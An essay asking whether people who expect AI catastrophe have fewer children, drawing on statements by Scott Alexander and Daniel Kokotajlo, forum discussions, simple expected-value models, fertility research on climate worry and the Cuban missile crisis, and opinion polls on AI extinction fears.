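Alexander allowed a 1 percent chance that the scientists were wrong and the planet was doomed, and asked whether it would be fair to have children at those odds. He concluded that it would, because his own parents had him under a nuclear threat that was probably worse at times, and he is grateful that they did. He now puts the chance of doom from AI at 20 percent. His gratitude can't establish at what risk between 1 and 20 percent a couple should decide against having children, because people can be glad to be alive however reckless their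 parents were.

Two days later, in a follow-up carried by the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2021), he came closer to saying when fear about the future should stop someone from having children. Some readers had called climate worry an excuse for avoiding parenthood, and he defended the worriers' sincerity. If you think the world is doomed and "its death throes will be pretty horrible," he wrote, that does sound like a good reason not to have children. Critics of AI-risk parents say something similar, but he was describing certain doom and a horrible end, and many people who believe AI may kill everyone expect neither.

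When he became a father himself, he mentioned AI but made no argument about it and didn't say how he had weighed the risk. *In The Long Run, We're All Dad* (2023) opens in a fertility clinic that February, where he imagined having an amazing kid, "but the world would end in 2027 and they'd never get a chance." This was one of several things he thought might go wrong, along with microplastics. After his twins were born in December, he told them they had arrived just in time for "a high-speed collision with the hinge of history." He also admitted to feeling "kind of bad" about bringing two conscious beings into a world of hostile, nuclear-armed states. His excuse, he said, was his enthusiasm for human progress, which they could enjoy and perhaps carry forward.

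Sotonye's *An Interview with Scott Alexander* took place when Alexander's twins were two months old. Alexander said that even a small chance of AI going rogue would be bad. He also said that he had waited to have children until everything was perfect, by which he meant the right partner, good money and work he could do from home. His later *Book Review: Selfish Reasons To Have More Kids* is mostly about how tiring toddlers are. In it he also wonders whether phones will ruin the twins, and concedes that his parents' fears about computers weren't baseless, since he "did sort of join a doomsday cult."

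## Believers whose forecasts changed their family plans, and the wider evidence

Daniel Kokotajlo, who risked his OpenAI equity when he left the company in 2024, had one child in 2022 and had decided against another. In the LessWrong thread *Is the AI timeline too short to have children*, he wrote that "the reason I don't have a second kid" was that his timelines had shortened, and ended the sentence with a crying face. His probability of powerful AI by 2040 had risen from 30 percent to more than 70, and by the time he wrote he expected it even sooner.

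His percentages are the chance that AI arrives by 2040, not the chance that it kills anyone. If the yearly chance of arrival were constant from 2022, a 30 percent chance by 2040 would mean a 50 percent chance by about 2057, when a child born in 2022 would be 35. With a 70 percent chance by 2040, the chance would reach 50 percent by about 2032, when that child would be ten.

Kokotajlo didn't think there was a clear answer for everyone. He thought a lot depended on whether someone was working to reduce the risk from AI and whether a child would interfere with that work, as he believed one would with his. In a September 2025 interview, *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027*, he argued that AGI could arrive by 2029. He doesn't seem to have said anything more publicly about his family plans.

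His case is close to what critics should want to see, since his plans changed as his forecast got worse. Nobody else can check whether he would otherwise have had the second child, but he was answering a stranger's question in a forum thread and had little to gain by lying.

A 2025 LessWrong essay mourning a life without AI is by someone who had no children yet and had hoped to raise some in a world much like today's. The writer thinks AI will more likely than not kill everyone within 20 years, and in the comments gives an 85 percent chance of superintelligence "within our lifetimes" and a p(doom) of about two thirds. The writer looked at a pair of winter boots and thought there would probably never be a reason to buy another.

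The writer's Substack was subtitled "I won't get to raise a family because of AGI." One commenter said it should begin "I don't want to," because anyone who wanted a fairly normal family had a better than 90 percent chance of having one. The writer replied that raising a family meant caring for children from birth to 18, which extinction within about 19 years would prevent, and that AI probably wouldn't stop anyone if it only meant getting a child to its first birthday. Someone else compared the writer to a couple whose genes make any child of theirs likely to die at three. Such a couple can reasonably say that they can't have children, even though they could conceive.

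Most of this argument about wording was about the forecast. The commenter who objected gave superintelligence a 1 percent chance of arriving within 20 years and a 5 percent chance of killing everyone within a century of being built. Multiplying these figures puts the risk to a child over the next 20 years at no more than 1 in 2,000. "I can't" does sound like an excuse when the risk is that low, but it's a fair description of what will probably happen if the writer's odds are right.

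Even so, the forecast alone didn't decide whether people had children. Another commenter thought it was fine to have a child you expect to die at 10 or 20, and would rather "lose a war with one more person on my team." This person had no children either, but because of a busy life and too little money for childcare. An observer who took childlessness as a sign of sincere belief would count this commenter as sincere, even though the forecast wasn't the reason they had no children.

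### Reasons to wait or to have none

One writer on the EA Forum plans to put off deciding whether to have children, and would probably have them only after AGI arrives, in order to see its effects first. On current forecasts, the writer would make the decision in their thirties. Extinction plays little part in this reasoning. The writer expects that any children would never need a job, and wonders whether they would live mostly in virtual worlds or marry an AI.

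Waiting is least risky for young people who expect AGI soon. Someone who is 25 and expects it within five years can decide at 30, but a woman of 38 with the same forecast may no longer be able to have children by then. One LessWrong commenter pointed out that finding a partner takes an unpredictable amount of time. One reason to hurry, according to someone in the 2022 thread, is that rapid changes in AI may demand a lot of parents' attention, and older children need less of it.

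Kokotajlo's concern about his work applies to fewer people but is harder to answer. On the EA Forum, a parent reported that they and their partner spent 40 hours a week on childcare, and that their infant needed feeding every two hours around the clock for three months. Suppose a researcher who has a child loses the equivalent of two years' work. That is about 7 percent of a 30-year career, but a quarter of the time left if AGI is eight years away. Effective altruists often reply that a child raised with their values might one day do more good than the parent gave up. That reply also fails if timelines are short, because a child born today would still be in primary school in eight years.

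Other effective altruists reply that many of their most productive colleagues have children. This shows that parents can do productive work, though it doesn't show that their work is unaffected. One of them separates the part of life lived for others from the part lived for family, and puts having children firmly in the second. For someone who makes that separation, the effect on their work isn't a reason against having children.

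The timing of the burdens matters to parents in any job. A commenter on *Would you have a baby in 2024?* described someone who sees the first few years as a chore, in which parents lose sleep, time and money, and expects the happiness to come later. Such a person could reasonably want children in general but not if timelines are short. The commenter thought the timelines would have to be pretty short, which makes sense if the chore lasts only a few years.

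Suppose parents score only their own enjoyment, at −4 for each of the first three years and +2 for each of the next fifteen. With no risk of catastrophe, the total is 18. If a catastrophe would end the scoring, a constant risk of 10 percent per decade lowers the expected total to about 15, and a risk of 50 percent lowers it to about 4.5. The total falls below zero once the risk passes roughly 68 percent per decade. That threshold would be lower for a couple who found the early years harder, but on this reasoning most people with moderate forecasts should have children.

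S-risk could count against having a child even at a low p(doom), because an unbearable life might be worse than none. One LessWrong commenter was very averse to having children because they feared creating someone who "may suffer unimaginably." When asked whether the same fear would also be a reason not to stay alive, the commenter said that accepting a risk for yourself is different from imposing it on a new person.

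People who study s-risks disagree about how likely they are, partly because the term covers so much. The same commenter noted that a thousand copies of today's Earth would qualify under common definitions, because they would contain a thousand times the suffering. Other scenarios involve suffering computer programs, or wild animals on colonized planets. A prospective parent needs to estimate the probability that their own child would be among the victims, which is much smaller. Suppose the child has a 1 percent chance of that outcome, a 20 percent chance of a short life that counts as neutral, and a 79 percent chance of a full life. On expected value, a couple should still have the child unless the terrible outcome is more than 79 times as bad as a full life is good. Some people reject this kind of trade-off. One commenter on the 2025 essay would refuse a 99.99 percent chance of utopia if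 it came with any chance of a thousand years of torture. Anyone who applied that rule to having children could never have a child as long as they thought such a future was possible.

Critics can test these reasons. If the early burdens of parenthood deter sincere believers, they should have fewer children than doubters, especially when they expect catastrophe within a few years. If work is the obstacle, the gap should be widest among people working on AI risk. A survey that recorded only p(doom) would miss people who stayed childless because they fear s-risk rather than extinction.

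### The comparison that is missing

Regular community surveys of Astral Codex Ten readers, LessWrong users and effective altruists are the obvious source of broader evidence, but nobody seems to have published an analysis relating respondents' p(doom) or timelines to the children they have or plan to have. The public cases alone can't show what most believers do, because people whose forecasts changed their lives have more reason to write about it than people who never connected the two.

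A useful analysis would compare believers with doubters inside the same community. Many rationalists are young and most are not religious, so they would probably have fewer children than the general public even if none of them worried about AI. *Marriage, Children, and Life Priorities* (Kearney, Wilson and Barson, 2026) surveyed nearly 8,000 American adults and found that religious people were substantially more interested in having children than nonreligious people. Conservatives were also more interested than liberals. The comparison would therefore need to control for religion, age and income, and preferably politics.

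It is less obvious whether researchers should control for relationship status. Single people have fewer children, but a frightening forecast may be one reason someone stops looking for a partner. If researchers compared only married believers with married doubters, they would miss that part of the effect.

They would also need the forecast from before the birth, since having a child might change it. In German survey data from 1984 to 2020, people's environmental concern tended to fall slightly in the first years after a birth and rise slightly in later years. If new parents' fear of AI also dips, a single survey would show parents worrying less than people without children, even if worry had never stopped anyone from having a child.

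The study wouldn't need an enormous sample. If 50 percent of doubters and 40 percent of believers had a child, researchers would need about 390 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent threshold. If only 20 percent of believers had a child, a large effect of the kind many critics assume, about 40 people in each group would be enough. Adjusting for age and the other factors would raise both numbers somewhat.

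### Climate worry and the Cuban missile crisis

Researchers have studied other fears about the future in more detail. Most studies of climate concern measure people's intentions about having children. Population Europe, a network of demographic research centers, reports that strong climate concern was associated with lower fertility intentions in Finland and Estonia, and more weakly in Sweden. The pattern came mainly from childless people who wanted no children, rather than from people who wanted smaller families. Population Europe considers an intention to stay childless a very good predictor of what people later do.

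*Are environmental concerns deterring people from having children?* (Powdthavee, Oswald and Lockwood, 2024) reviews a 2021 study of about 300 young British adults that used climate change as its example of an existential risk. The study found no clear relationship between participants' climate beliefs and either their ideal number of children or the age at which they hoped to start having them.

Powdthavee and colleagues then looked at actual births among 1,972 childless adults from a long-running British household survey. They recorded the adults' environmental habits between 2012 and 2014 and checked who had a child over the next six years. They estimate that a person entirely unconcerned about green behavior was just over 50 percent more likely to have a child than a deeply committed environmentalist, after adjusting for age, income, education, marriage, health and optimism, among other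 things.

If believers and doubters about AI differed by the same ratio, 50 percent of doubters and about 33 percent of believers would have a child. A birth would then be weak evidence of doubt, lowering an observer's confidence in a believer's sincerity from 80 percent to about 73 percent in the earlier Bayes example.

Even that may be too generous to the critics, because the study measured whether people switched off lights, took their own shopping bags and flew less, not how frightened they were. Someone who does all this may stay childless to avoid adding to carbon emissions, rather than out of fear for the child. The paper also suggests that people who care less about material things may want both a greener life and a freer one with fewer children. Religion could matter too, but it isn't among the controls the paper lists.

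*Climate change narratives and first births in the UK* (Weychert, Vignoli and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the AI question. The researchers built a monthly index of climate coverage in The Guardian and The Sun and matched it to records from the same household survey for 2009 to 2021. Heavy coverage was associated with fewer first births, but only among people with strong pro-environmental attitudes. This pattern did not differ significantly by how much long-term risk people saw from climate change.

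Perceived long-term risk is the closest measure in these studies to a p(doom). If AI works the same way, a person's stated probability may predict their family plans less well than how much they think about the subject day to day. But few people in the British survey would have expected climate change to kill their children before adulthood, as some AI-risk believers expect of AI, so the result is weak evidence about people with forecasts that extreme.

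Nuclear war is a better match for sudden extinction. In *Reproductive Behaviour at the End of the World* (2012), Raschky and Wang studied American births after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war. They compared the change in births in the states most exposed to attack with the change elsewhere, a method called difference-in-differences. Births rose in states nearer Cuba and in states with more military installations. The national average did not change, according to a passage from the paper quoted in the Dupuy Institute's *We Will Bury You, Part Dva* (2018).

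The later journal version, *Reproductive behaviour at the end of the world*, adds that births fell in states farther from Cuba. The economists suggest that people who expect to die soon stop worrying about the future, while people who expect to live through the aftermath of a catastrophe avoid having children. If so, believers who expect quick extinction might be no less likely than anyone else to have a child, and only those who fear a long, terrible future would be put off.

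This would be awkward for the critics if it held for AI, but one crisis lasting less than two weeks can't establish that it does. The study compares states, not individuals, so it doesn't show that the people who conceived were the frightened ones. Many of the pregnancies may also have been unplanned. Kokotajlo had years to think about a second child, so his was a different kind of decision from conceiving during a frightening week.

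### Majorities who say they are worried

Concern that AI could cause human extinction is now common outside LessWrong. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (September 30, 2026) found that 73 percent of Americans were concerned about AI potentially threatening human survival. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, noted that they were much more worried about people using AI to harm others than about this threat.

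*Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), a post on the blog SmarterArticles, cites two polls with blunter questions. In October 2025, YouGov asked 1,770 adults how likely AI was to destroy humanity, and 53 percent said somewhat or very likely. Public First polled 2,064 adults for Politico in mid-September 2026, the week after Coxon's resignation. In that poll, 17 percent thought it almost certain that advanced AI would someday destroy humanity, 20 percent saw a significant risk and 26 percent a moderate one. The post contrasts these majorities with the roughly 300 people who marched in London in February 2026. The campaign group PauseAI called that march the largest protest ever held specifically about AI safety.

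Critics of AI-risk parents could make the same complaint about the public. If the 53 percent in the YouGov poll had children only a tenth as often as everyone else, American births would fall by nearly half, and nothing like that has happened. The polls can't show whether those respondents doubt what they said or believe it and have children anyway. The poll questions also gave no time frame, and most respondents have probably never worked out what their answer implies for a child.

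No pollster seems to have asked in 2025 or 2026 whether AI has changed people's plans for children. The closest poll is one Harris ran for the finance company Credit Karma in April 2026, reported by Philomath News. It surveyed 629 Americans aged 18 to 45 who didn't want children, didn't want more, or weren't sure. Their answers were mainly about money, but 22 percent were concerned about the kind of world a child would grow up in, and 10 percent mentioned climate change or the environment. AI isn't among the published reasons, though some of the 22 percent may have had it in mind.

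People's general worries about the world may matter even less than that poll suggests. In *Most Americans who aren't having children don't want to*, the sociologist Cohen (2026) used a 2024 Pew Research Center survey that asked childless adults how much each of ten possible reasons for not having children mattered. Personal preference dominated, meaning that people didn't want children, didn't like them or wanted other things more. If AI-risk believers are at all similar, many of the childless ones would have been childless anyway.

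The Harris poll also came five months before the warnings from Anthropic's staff reached the general public. A baby conceived in the week Coxon resigned would be due around June 2027, so birth records can't yet show whether those warnings had any effect. Even then, birth certificates won't record what the parents thought about AI. The British household survey that the climate researchers used could link parents' views on AI to later births if somebody added a question about AI and followed the same people for another six years.
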